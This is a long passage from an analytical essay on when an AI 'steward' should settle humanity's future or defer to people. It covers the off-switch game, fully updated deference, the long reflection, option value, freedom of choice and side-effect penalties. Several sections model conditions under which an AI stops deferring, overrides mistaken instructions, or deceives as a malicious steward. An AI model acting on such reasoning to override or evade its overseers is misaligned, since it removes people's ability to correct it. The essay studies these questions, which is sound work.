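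Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI would want to leave a decision to a person. Their robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The action gives the human some value *U*, which may be negative, and switching off gives zero. If the human always allows actions with positive *U* and stops the others, the robot never loses by waiting. Its gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

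Pr(*U* > 0) × E[*U* given *U* > 0] and Pr(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* given *U* < 0].

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user, and the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, she has a 60 percent chance of agreeing, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking gains 8 because it avoids a 40 percent chance of a bad booking, which would lose 20 on average. The steward's 18 comes from the same kind of calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise compare their result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

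But once the robot is certain what the human wants, it should defer only if the human never makes mistakes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

If the steward thinks A is right with probability *c*, and people choose correctly with probability *q* whichever arrangement is right, then choosing A is worth 40 + 60*c* and deferring is worth 40 + 60*q*. Leaving aside any loss from delay, the steward should defer only if *q* is greater than *c*. People who are right 80 percent of the time can help today, when the steward is 70 percent sure, but not once it is 90 percent sure. The learning that makes waiting worthwhile therefore also removes the steward's reason to defer, which AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference.

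For people who make more mistakes when less is at stake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ²*s* − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here *s* is the average rate at which a higher *U* raises the chance that the human approves, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the human's decisions follow *U* closely. If lightning operated the switch, *s* would be zero and deferring could only lose value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that an AI facing an imperfect human will defer only if it is uncertain.

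*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does. The AI loses nothing by always deferring if the human knows everything it knows, and nothing by never deferring if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, the best plan may be for the AI to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational. In one example, only the user knows which version of an operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version its code fits. The best plan is for the AI to run code for the older version without asking, since a mismatch there does little harm, and to ask only about code for the newer version, which could crash the computer. This plan has an average value of 1.75, compared with 1 if the AI always asks. Garber and colleagues also found cases in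 which giving the human more information makes the AI defer less.

Even a small chance of misunderstanding can be enough to make an AI stop deferring. In another of Neth's examples, the value of the hotel is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is always reliable. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time, because she misspeaks or deceives herself, the assistant does better by not asking. It could still listen to her and then decide for itself, but Neth points out that learning from someone is different from deferring to them. A steward that is 90 percent sure of A would still be 69 percent sure after people with 80 percent accuracy chose B, so it could hold a worldwide vote, learn from the result, and still put A in place.

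Neth adds that some reasonable agents don't even value free information. An AI may avoid evidence if it gives extra weight to the worst outcome, because the evidence could be misleading, or if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

How worrying this is depends on whether the AI's starting beliefs are sensible. If they are, ignoring a mistaken instruction helps the person who gave it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want does better than one that always obeys. The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of people. If its model leaves out something they care about, it obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that simply follows orders. For example, a steward that saw no value in keeping a language alive would treat people's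 objections to losing it as mistakes. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend leaning towards obedience until the models are better. Neth has less confidence in uncertainty as a safeguard, because giving an AI the right beliefs about human preferences is presumably as hard as giving it the right goal.

### People who would use the options badly

Some people argue for preventing human extinction partly because our descendants could decide to stop later if the future turns out badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think this adds little, although they favor preventing extinction for other reasons. They expect most of the harm in possible futures to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option to stop. Kinder and wiser agents might use it, but they would probably have settled space in a fairly good way already.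 *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same point about futures with astronomical suffering. A world whose inhabitants could think things through together and agree to end it would hardly be a dystopia.

The running example has a version of this problem, because living people would decide whether to protect later generations. B might be right because living people tend to take too much, and they may vote against it for the same reason. If they choose A 95 percent of the time when A is right, waiting and letting them choose is better than settling now only if they also choose B at least 39 percent of the time when B is right. If they would choose B only 20 percent of the time when it is right, waiting is worth 78.5, less than settling now.

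But a steward that stabilizes the world removes much of the danger, because it keeps out the misaligned AI systems and dictators who control most of the bad futures in the original argument. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* says the title is too broad because the essay objects to only one argument for preventing extinction. Lukas Gloor, whom the essay quotes in support, grants that option value still counts for something, since descendants will know more about the world and may have some risks left to reduce. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom it also quotes, warns that if people spread through space before reflecting, the distances could stop them from coordinating later, which gives the steward a reason to delay space settlement.

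Bad human values are harder for a steward to protect against. In another comment on the essay, a reader says that even thoughtful people might punish outsiders, embrace harsh retribution, or accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous gains. The reader adds that if machines obsessed with paperclips held a long debate about whether to make them green or blue, nobody else would find it reassuring. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful, because they think future agents are very unlikely to value exactly what we find bad. But people can do great harm without valuing it, as in their own example of factory farming, which people developed to eat meat rather than to hurt animals.

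Keeping options open also leaves people able to do harm. Suppose they might choose a third arrangement, C, which is worth −100 and would never be the steward's pick. If they otherwise choose correctly 80 percent of the time, a chance of C above about 0.5 percent makes handing the choice back worse than settling now. The steward could forbid C and let people choose between A and B. If it mistakenly banned the right arrangement 1 percent of the time, that would lose only about half a unit. But each ban settles part of the future, and a steward that banned everything it thought wrong would leave people nothing to choose.

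People's values may also drift while they deliberate, changing in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection, for example because propaganda wore them down or they grew used to comfort. Suppose they would choose correctly 80 percent of the time without drift, but no better than a coin flip with it. Then settling now is better if the chance of drift is above 5.6 percent.

It is hard to tell drift from learning. A slaveholder in 1750 would have seen the end of slavery as terrible drift, and a steward that protected his generation's values would have protected slavery. Settling on A today also preserves whatever is wrong with present values. The steward can avoid some of this by guarding against particular causes of drift, such as manipulation and censorship, instead of judging people's conclusions. It must still decide which influences are legitimate, and people disagree about that too.

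### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for leaving the choice to people is the long reflection, which Toby Ord and MacAskill have both promoted. *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's three-phase strategy for humanity from *The Precipice*. Humanity first makes itself safe from existential risk, then reflects at length on what is worth doing, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. A steward could keep humanity safe while people reflected.

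Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects several proposals for how long this should last. They range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to tens of thousands of years in a research agenda by Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years in an interview with MacAskill. By the rate formula used earlier, with no discounting of the future, waiting an average of a million years for an answer that is certain is worthwhile only if the hazard is below about one in 4.6 million a year. If people then choose correctly only 80 percent of the time, the hazard must be below about one in 14 million a year. To keep the hazard that low, the steward would have to protect people from natural disasters as well as from each other.

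MacAskill has since become less attached to a long period of reflection. In a footnote to the newsletter edition of his essay on viatopia, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he writes that superintelligence could do so much thinking that reflection might not take long in calendar time. That would reduce the hazard, but it matters who does the reflecting. If people have to follow the arguments, the debate can't go much faster than they can read and talk. If AI systems do most of the reflecting and people approve the result, the policy is closer to letting the steward choose.

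Hanson thinks the idea is spectacularly bad. Many small, harmless-looking choices add up within decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. Stopping such changes for centuries would take something like a world government, far more intrusive than what is needed to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the ban on change, it might last forever. If people are right 80 percent of the time and a permanent ban is worth 60, a 3.6 percent chance of such a ban is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting over settling now.

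A defender could reply that the steward needs to forbid only a few acts, such as sending out ships that nobody can call back, and can let culture and technology change freely. That would make the wait much less oppressive. But it's hard to say which changes to forbid, because almost any change short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort. A steward that allowed everything reversible in principle might find after two centuries that one group owned nearly everything on Earth and would not permit arrangement B. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related objection that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that humanity may not be able to finish the first before starting the second. For example, watching every laboratory makes the world safer but leaves people less free to try other ways of living.

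Reflection may also fail to produce an answer. People might never agree, or somebody might hijack the process. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that any process of reflection is only a stand-in for a person's true values, and that the result depends on details such as the order in which they learn facts. Slightly different versions could reach strongly opposed conclusions. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines the right arrangement as the one people would prefer after ideal reflection. If one good process favors A and another favors B, there is no single right answer, so neither people nor the steward can be 80 or 100 percent accurate.

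The steward could test for this problem by letting several communities deliberate separately. If they agreed despite reading different books in a different order, that would be some evidence that their answer didn't depend on the route they took. If they disagreed, the steward would at least know not to make one community's conclusion permanent for everybody. The steward would have to keep the communities fairly independent, though, and people might resent being kept from talking to other communities for an experiment.

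### Reasons to let people choose anyway

A reader of MacAskill's essay asked in a comment on Forethought's newsletter whether a safe and well-aligned superintelligence wouldn't be far better than people at answering such questions. It is far better by assumption in the running example, where ignoring this makes the outcome worse by 12.

Advice from the steward could make the loss from letting people choose much smaller. Suppose the steward tells people what it has learned, and three-quarters of those who would have chosen wrongly accept the correction. The chance of a correct decision then rises from 80 to 95 percent, and the loss falls from 12 to 3. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, a perfectly rational human can take over the decision with no loss. But real people can't take in everything a steward knows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*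 (2025) points out that even with superintelligent advisers, the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions will limit good decision-making. It also quotes Robert F. Kennedy's view that if the American government had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours during the Cuban missile crisis, it would have taken a much riskier course. A steward that keeps the world stable can at least give people more time to decide.

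Better choices would also make the other dangers easier to accept. The table shows how large each risk can be before letting people choose becomes worse than settling now, taking one risk at a time:

| The danger | If people are otherwise right 80% of the time | If they are otherwise right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| They choose something worth −100 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Their values drift until they choose no better than a coin flip | 5.6% | 37% |
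| The wait never ends and is worth 60 | 3.6% | 27% |

However, people who accept all of the steward's advice will be right exactly as often as it is, so they can no longer catch its mistakes. That doesn't matter if the steward is always right, but people may have no way to check, since the settlement of space happens only once.

From people's point of view, then, the steward may be an imperfect chooser too. Suppose there is some chance that it only seems benevolent and would impose something worth −100, while otherwise it always chooses correctly. If that chance is above 6 percent, letting the steward choose is worth less than the 88 that people would get by choosing for themselves, leaving out the loss from delay, which is the same either way. If the flawed steward would instead pick the wrong arrangement, worth 40, the chance has to be above 20 percent. Someone who thinks a few percent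 is a reasonable level of doubt about an AI that controls the world could easily think the 12 worth giving up.

A rule requiring a steward to hand back the choice wouldn't restrain a malicious one that already had complete power and was willing to deceive. The rule is more useful for an AI that means well and follows its developers' rules but is mistaken about what people want, like the robots with missing information in Milli and colleagues' work. It could also help people notice trouble early, because an AI that refused to hand back small choices would be breaking a rule that everyone knew about.

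Another reason is that people's choices may partly determine what is good for them. A trust for later generations might work well if people adopted it themselves and felt bound to look after it, but badly if the steward imposed it and they looked for ways around it. Whichever arrangement people choose then becomes the right one because they will make it work. Here the choice improves how the arrangement turns out, which differs from valuing choice for its own sake or holding that a good result imposed by a dictator can't be near-best, a view that MacAskill's definition of an outcome permits.

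Suppose there are two kinds of case. In the first, whatever people choose is worth 100, and anything the steward imposes is worth only 40. In the second, a right choice is worth 100 and a wrong one 40, no matter who makes it, and people are right 80 percent of the time while the steward is always right. Letting people choose is then at least as good as letting the steward choose if at least one case in six is of the first kind. If advice has raised people's accuracy in the second kind to 95 percent, one in 21 is enough.

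A very capable steward might predict what people would choose and put it in place for them. That would work if the choice mattered only as evidence of which arrangement suited them, but not if people had to choose for themselves before they would accept the result as theirs. The steward could learn much about which is true by comparing how people treat smaller arrangements they chose with how they treat ones it chose for them.

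## Valuing options whose future uses are unknown

So far, the steward has known what it was choosing between. But people in the year 1000 who wanted to keep options open for us could not have listed radio frequencies or satellite orbits among the things worth sharing. Similarly, people who spend the next century arguing about space may end up wanting something nobody has thought of yet. The steward still has to decide how much to give up for such possibilities.

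### Paying for something you may never use

In *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, Weisbrod (1964) pointed out that people may pay to keep something available even if they never use it. Suppose a private park can't cover its costs from entrance fees, so its owner plans to close it and cut down the trees. Thousands of people who have never visited might each pay a little to keep the chance of going, but the owner has no practical way to charge them. Weisbrod concluded that society may gain from subsidizing a good like this.

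Economists later defined option value as the amount such a person would pay beyond the benefit she expects. If she has a 10 percent chance of wanting to visit the park, and the visit would be worth $100 more to her than the fee, her expected benefit is $10. If she would pay $12 today to keep the park open, her option value is $2, which she pays for much the same reason people buy insurance. Option value can also be negative. If she would want to visit only after becoming rich, paying now takes money from her while she is poor, so she may offer less than $10.

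Richard Zeckhauser disagreed with Weisbrod in *Resource allocation with probabilistic individual preferences*. If a park could charge each visitor exactly what the visit was worth to them, a potential visitor would gain nothing by going, so she would pay nothing to keep the park open.

Quasi-option value comes from learning and, unlike Weisbrod's option value, doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Weisbrod's concept is harder for a steward to use because it relies on what people would pay. People who haven't been born can't pay for anything, and the rich can pay more than the poor. A person also has to know roughly what a park is for before she can say what it's worth to her.

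### Ranking menus

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who don't know what they will want later. Instead of asking what they would pay, he asked how they rank menus, meaning sets of options from which they will later choose one. He assumed three things:

- The person can rank all the menus consistently.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu made from it.
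- If adding some options doesn't improve a menu, adding them still doesn't help after the menu has grown in other ways.

For example, if a second fish dish adds nothing to a menu that has one fish dish, it also adds nothing to a menu with fish and steak. Kreps proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks each menu *x* as if by the formula

V(*x*) = Σ*ₛ* max over *b* in *x* of U(*b*, *s*).

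Here *s* is a taste the person might turn out to have, and U(*b*, *s*) is the worth of option *b* to someone with that taste. The menu's value is the sum, across all possible tastes, of the worth of its best option for each taste. Kreps derived the list of possible tastes from the rankings instead of assuming it, which seems to be just what a steward needs if nobody can say what future people will want.

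Unfortunately, the same rankings fit more than one list. Suppose people could mine a moon, build on it or leave it wild, and that all they can say today is that they prefer longer menus to shorter ones. Either of these sets of tastes would explain that:

| Possible taste | Mine | Build | Leave wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First set, taste 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First set, taste 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
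| Second set, taste 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second set, taste 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second set, taste 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the first set of tastes, menus of one, two and three options are worth 4, 5 and 6. With the second set, they are worth 6, 8 and 9. Both sets rank longer menus higher, although they have no taste in common. But with the first set, the third option adds as much value as the second option did, while with the second set it adds only half as much. The steward therefore can't work out from a ranking of menus how much to give up to keep the third option open.

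Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solve much of this problem by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a menu offers a choice between mining the moon and tossing a coin to decide whether to build on it or leave it wild. We then add a third option, a coin toss between mining and building. With the first set of tastes, the menu's value stays at 5, because one of the existing options is always at least as good as the new one. With the second set, it rises from 7.5 to 8, because someone who likes building best and mining second would choose the new coin toss. One can tell the two sets apart by asking about enough menus of this kind. Dekel and colleagues prove that if people's later choices follow expected utility, the set of possible tastes is essentially unique, and so is the way the tastes combine, which makes it meaningful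 to compare the gain from a second option with the gain from a third.

They also drop the assumption that a longer menu is never worse. People may prefer a shorter menu to avoid temptation, to bind themselves in a negotiation, or because a longer one is too complicated to think about. Their method can identify when a person wants commitment as well as when they want flexibility.

How a person ranks menus, or sets of options, doesn't show how likely they think a future taste is separately from how strong it would be. Making a taste twice as likely and half as strong leaves its contribution to a menu's value unchanged. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) recovers people's beliefs by letting their choice of menu depend on facts that anyone can check. A steward might ask people to rank menus first assuming that the moon has microbes, then assuming that it doesn't.

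The main limitation for the steward is that all these menus contain known options. Dekel and colleagues treat their model as one of unforeseen contingencies, though they stay agnostic about whether the person really fails to foresee anything. But the model still requires a list of the available actions, which the steward may not have.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the right arrangement is one nobody has thought of, and that otherwise A is 70 percent likely to be right, as before. Settling on A is then worth 77.8 instead of 82. If waiting will reveal the right arrangement and leave it available, the steward should give up at most 22.2 to wait. If waiting keeps only A and B available, the limit is 16.2. Leaving room for an unknown arrangement is therefore worth 6. If that arrangement would be worth 200 when right, the 22.2 limit rises to 32.2.

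Nobody can observe the 10 percent or the 200, but the steward could get a starting point by studying how often past debates ended in an answer that wasn't on the original list. For example, few people who argued in 1700 about who should govern proposed a vote for every adult.

### When future tastes are uncertain

*Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) shows that not knowing what our descendants will want isn't by itself a reason to conserve more. In its first model, a society slowly uses up a fixed stock of something like oil. At some unknown date, people's tastes will change, and they will get either more or less welfare from any given amount of oil.

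Suppose future generations are equally likely to value oil 50 percent more or 50 percent less. The average change is zero, and Beltratti and colleagues prove that society should then use the oil exactly as if tastes would never change. If the chance of the increase is 60 percent, oil will be worth 10 percent more on average. If society also knows when the change will come, it should use less at first because of the expected rise in value, not because of the uncertainty.

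They explain the result by saying that their planner dislikes risk to consumption but is neutral about risk to tastes. Another explanation is that the new taste, when it arrives, raises or lowers the value of every possible use of the remaining oil in the same proportion. The best way to use up that oil stays the same, so people gain nothing by saving more of it until they learn the new taste.

In the running example, suppose people are equally likely to come to care 50 percent more or 50 percent less about the resources of space, while A is still 70 percent likely to be right. The most the steward should give up to wait is then 27 in the first case and 9 in the second, so the average is still 18. Uncertainty about future tastes raises that figure only if those tastes might change which arrangement is right.

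In the second model of Beltratti and colleagues, people also value the stock itself, as they might value a standing forest. The change in taste affects the value they place on the forest but not on timber. Now the news does matter, because people who come to care less about the forest can cut more of it, while people who come to care more can't undo earlier cutting. This is Arrow and Fisher's reason for caution. But before the change, society may need to preserve either more or less forest than it would if tastes were fixed. It should preserve less if people are very unlikely to come to value forests more.

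*Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* (Gollier 2017) finds that another kind of uncertainty, about how well other goods can replace what nature provides, does raise the value of nature. For example, a water-treatment plant might replace most of what a wetland does or hardly any of it, and not knowing which increases the wetland's economic value. If beliefs about replaceability follow a bell curve, the value of the wetland's future services becomes infinite. This is more a warning that the answer can depend on the most extreme possibilities in the curve than a reason to pay any price for a wetland.

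### When even the probabilities are unknown

The steward's 70 percent confidence in A may also be too precise. Heal and Millner (2017) argue that for problems such as climate change and the loss of species, people may want a decision rule that, unlike ordinary expected utility, can reflect a lack of confidence in their information. Economists call this kind of uncertainty "ambiguity".

Suppose the steward knows only that A's probability of being right is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. One cautious rule is to judge each plan by the worst probability in that range. Settling on A is then worth 70, its value if the probability is 0.5, and settling on B is worth 46, its value if the probability is 0.9. Waiting for a certain answer is worth 100 before any losses, whichever probability is correct, so the most the steward should give up to wait rises from 18 to 30.

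But the dangers of waiting may be ambiguous too. Suppose the total chance of extinction during the wait could be anything up to 30 percent, and settling would end that danger. At worst, waiting is then worth 70 minus the usual loss of 5 from delay, or 65. Settling on A is worth 70 at worst, so a steward that follows the same cautious rule should now settle.

In economic models, ambiguity about the future can either delay an irreversible decision or bring it forward. In *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem* (2020), a firm that faces more ambiguity about future business conditions invests less, because it plans for the worst of them. In *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* (2024), decision makers who are more averse to ambiguity may give up an asset irreversibly sooner. Miao and Wang's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2004) explains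 that ambiguity about what follows an irreversible act tends to delay it, while ambiguity about what happens during the wait tends to bring it forward. It adds that the naive net present value rule can be optimal for someone extremely averse to ambiguity, because they expect so little from the future that they place almost no value on being able to act later.

Judging by the worst case is an extreme rule. *A Knightian Irreversible Investment Problem* uses it, but *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) cites evidence that some investors like ambiguity, and uses a weighted average that gives the worst case weight α and the best case weight 1 − α. With the range of 0.5 to 0.9, the best case for A is worth 94, so the most the steward should give up to wait for a certain answer is 6 + 24α. This limit is 6 for a complete optimist (α = 0), 30 for a complete pessimist (α = 1), and again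 18 for a steward that weights the two cases equally.

The worst-case rule can also make a steward abandon its own plan. Suppose waiting brings only a verdict that is 70 percent likely to be correct. A steward that always follows the verdict gets 82, whatever A's true probability. That is 12 more than the worst case for settling now, so the steward waits. But if the verdict then favors B, A's probability could be anywhere from 30 to about 79 percent. At worst, A is worth 58 and B about 52, so the steward picks A. It would also have picked A if the verdict had favored A, so waiting gains it nothing. A steward that uses this rule would have to bind itself in advance to follow the verdict, or else recognize that it won't follow it and settle at once.

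The choice of range matters as much as the rule. If A's probability could be as low as 0.3, the most the steward should give up rises from 30 to 42, however unlikely 0.3 is. People can therefore widen the range for A to argue for waiting, or the range for the dangers of waiting to argue for settling. Worst-case reasoning helps check whether a plan would survive an error in the estimates, but I don't expect it to resolve an argument between two people who fear different errors.

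### Valuing choice for its own sake

All the reasons given so far for keeping options open depend on somebody using them. Some people also think it is good to have a choice even when it makes no difference to the result. The economist Amartya Sen compares two people who go without food. One has nothing to eat, while the other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat at any time. Sen thinks the second person is better off, although both are equally hungry.

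Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Sen's distinction between two aspects of freedom. The process aspect concerns how a choice comes about. Foster imagines a graduate named Jill who becomes a teacher after her society has closed engineering, her first choice, to women. The opportunity aspect concerns how good a range of options a person has. An AI steward that settles humanity's future would reduce people's freedom in both respects.

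To include opportunity in a calculation, one needs a way to measure it. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they give:

- All menus with only one option give the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

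They proved that the only way to rank menus that satisfies all three axioms is by their number of options. Foster gives a short proof. The first axiom implies that mining alone and building alone give equal freedom. The third implies that the two menus remain equal when we add "leave wild" to both. Repeating this step shows that any two menus of the same length are equal. The second and third axioms together imply that adding an option always increases freedom, so a longer menu gives more freedom than a shorter one.

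Trivial variants then count fully. If the steward banned arrangement B but offered a hundred versions of A that differed only in the color of the share certificates, people would rank as freer because they would have a hundred options instead of two. Foster traces the problem to the first axiom, which ignores what the options are. Even when he weakens the other two until hardly anybody would object to them, the only rankings left are still based on the number of options, possibly up to some maximum. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, examined several ways to count only options that are different enough from each other, without using anyone's preferences, and found that each led to an impossibility result.

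A better approach is to consider again the tastes people might have. Foster says that one menu gives at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's for every taste the person might have. By this test, offering a certificate in a hundred colors adds nothing if nobody will care about the color. The test leaves many pairs of menus unranked, but Foster describes Kenneth Arrow's way of completing the ranking, which gives each taste a probability and averages the value of the best option. This is nearly Kreps's formula. If every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to counting options. So counting makes some sense for a steward that knows nothing about future people, but a steward knows at least that they will care more about who owns the asteroids than about the color of the certificates.

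Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, goes further, using an insurance example to argue that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. Reasonable people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without, so having both options should offer a better choice than being forced to buy it. Adding a third option, free insurance, which every reasonable person would prefer to the other two, shouldn't make the choice worse. But the three options offer no better choice than free insurance alone, since no reasonable person would pick either of the others. It follows that being forced to take free insurance offers a better choice than being forced to buy insurance, which can't be right because neither offers any choice.

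Someone who values choice could reply that adding an option can make a choice less valuable, as when free insurance becomes available and leaves nothing to decide. This reply seems reasonable, but it oddly implies that the steward would destroy the special value of letting people choose if it discovered an arrangement clearly better than all the others and told everyone about it. The process aspect of freedom avoids this difficulty, because people can still object to having even an obviously good arrangement forced on them.

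### Putting human control before everything else

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026). They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up people's control of the future to have it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also warned that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A steward as defined here would probably be such an AI.

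Taken literally, the statement gives human control absolute priority, so that no benefit could ever make up for losing it. To see what that involves, it helps to start with a limited value. Suppose that having the steward impose an arrangement is *K* units worse than having people choose the same arrangement. Suppose also that people would choose correctly 80 percent of the time after a wait, that the delay loses 5, and that extinction is worth 0. Settling on A is then worth 82 − *K*, which gives these limits:

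| Value of people choosing (*K*) | Most worth giving up to wait | Highest acceptable risk of extinction during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 40 | 46 | 47% |
| 82 | 88 | 94% |
| Unlimited | No limit | Any risk |

Someone for whom *K* is above 82 thinks that having the steward impose a well-meant arrangement, even one that is probably right, is worse than extinction. Some people may believe that, but many who say control should never be given up probably don't. They don't need to believe it to have a reason to hand back the choice. Letting people choose instead of the steward loses 12 in this example, so they only need to value control at more than 12.

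Extinction would end human control, so a defender of absolute priority could count it as a loss of control. The steward should then choose the plan with the smallest total chance of losing control, regardless of anything else. Suppose one plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending human control and otherwise leads to a future worth 95. A second plan lowers that chance by one in a million and otherwise leads to a future worth 41. The steward would have to choose the second plan, giving up more than half the value of the future for a reduction in risk too small to measure. Giving the loss of control a value of minus infinity doesn't solve the problem. Every plan carries some chance of losing control, so every plan would have an expected value of minus infinity and the steward couldn't compare them.

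Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, conclude that even human extinction doesn't merit infinite negative utility. If they are right, it's hard to see why losing control would merit it, since people who lose control but survive may still have lives worth living.

If a steward ignores risks below some threshold, such as 1 percent, the threshold has to apply to the total risk from all its decisions. Otherwise, the steward could make 100 separate decisions, each with a 0.9 percent chance of ending human control, and have about a 60 percent chance of ending it overall. With a limit on total risk, each risk the steward accepts leaves less room for others, so it has to decide which benefits justify the risk.

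Refusing to build superintelligence doesn't eliminate the risk either. OpenAI argues that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, which implies that others might go ahead if one lab stopped. Under its proposal, the limits on AI's abilities could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and "enough" presumably means that some risk remains. Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen if one didn't.

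The statement makes more sense as a promise not to hand over control deliberately than as a rule for comparing small risks. Even someone whose *K* is limited can have good reason to make such a promise. Other labs and the public can more easily see whether a company has kept it than whether the company has correctly weighed control against faster cures for disease. The promise also guards against self-serving reasoning, since a developer who stands to profit from a handover may find it easy to conclude that the benefits are worth slightly more than control.

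## Putting the price into an AI's decision rule

A promise not to hand over control covers one very large decision. An AI that acts thousands of times a day also needs a way to compare small losses of options with ordinary gains. Researchers have tried to build this comparison into the reward function, the formula that scores an AI's actions. Their usual example is a robot that has to cross a room where a vase stands on the shortest path. If the designer rewards only speed, the robot will break the vase.

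Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty, so that at each step the AI receives

*r* − β*d*.

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the AI's actions have reduced what can still be done, and β sets how much reward the AI will give up to keep *d* low. If β is 3, the AI will give up three units of reward to avoid one unit of *d*. The rule uses a penalty instead of a ban on irreversible acts because a robot that was forbidden to break eggs could never make an omelette, however much people wanted one.

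### A bonus for later tasks

Two years later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may want the AI to do something else afterwards in the same place. They add a bonus for the state *s* in which the AI leaves the world:

β × Σ*ᵢ* F(*i*) V*ᵢ*(*s*).

F(*i*) is the chance that the next task will be task *i*, and V*ᵢ*(*s*) is how well the AI could do that task starting from *s*. A task that takes *N* more steps has value γ^*N*, where γ is slightly below 1, and an impossible task has value 0. The full formula also adds a small fraction of the bonus at every earlier step, which we can ignore here.

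Suppose the shortcut earns a task reward of 10 but breaks the vase, while a detour earns 9 and leaves it intact. There are four equally likely later tasks, and one of them is to put flowers in the vase. Each task has a value of 0.8 if the robot can still do it, which corresponds to completing it about 22 steps later when γ is 0.99. The average value is 0.8 after the detour and 0.6 after the shortcut, because the flower task is no longer possible. If the robot gives this average a weight of β, the totals are 10 + 0.6β for the shortcut and 9 + 0.8β for the detour, so it spares the vase if β is above 5. In general, it will give up as much as 0.2β in task reward to keep the vase intact.

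The robot can also care too much about later tasks. Suppose that standing still at the start earns nothing for the present task but leaves the robot closer to all the later ones, giving them an average value of 0.95. Once β is above 60, the robot never sets off. Krakovna and colleagues tried values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the highest at which the AI still finished its task. In this example, that method would give a β just under 60, at which the robot values the vase at almost 12, more than the whole task. This is a sensible way to avoid side effects in a test, but the β it gives depends on how high β can go before the robot stops finishing the task, not on what the vase is worth.

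The same formula gives the steward's price if we replace the later tasks with the two possible answers about space, A and B. With β equal to 1, the bonus is 100 while both answers are open and 82 once the steward has settled on A. The difference is 18, the same price as before. The formula also averages in the same way as Kreps's formula for menus.

This match depends on using real probabilities and real values. Krakovna and colleagues instead treat every possible goal as equally likely. A steward that gave A and B equal weight would give up as much as 30 to wait, even though it believes A is probably right. The formula also assumes that the AI will know which later task it faces. If the steward will only have a verdict that is right 80 percent of the time, it should give up at most 6 to wait, and the formula's bonus is three times as large as it should be.

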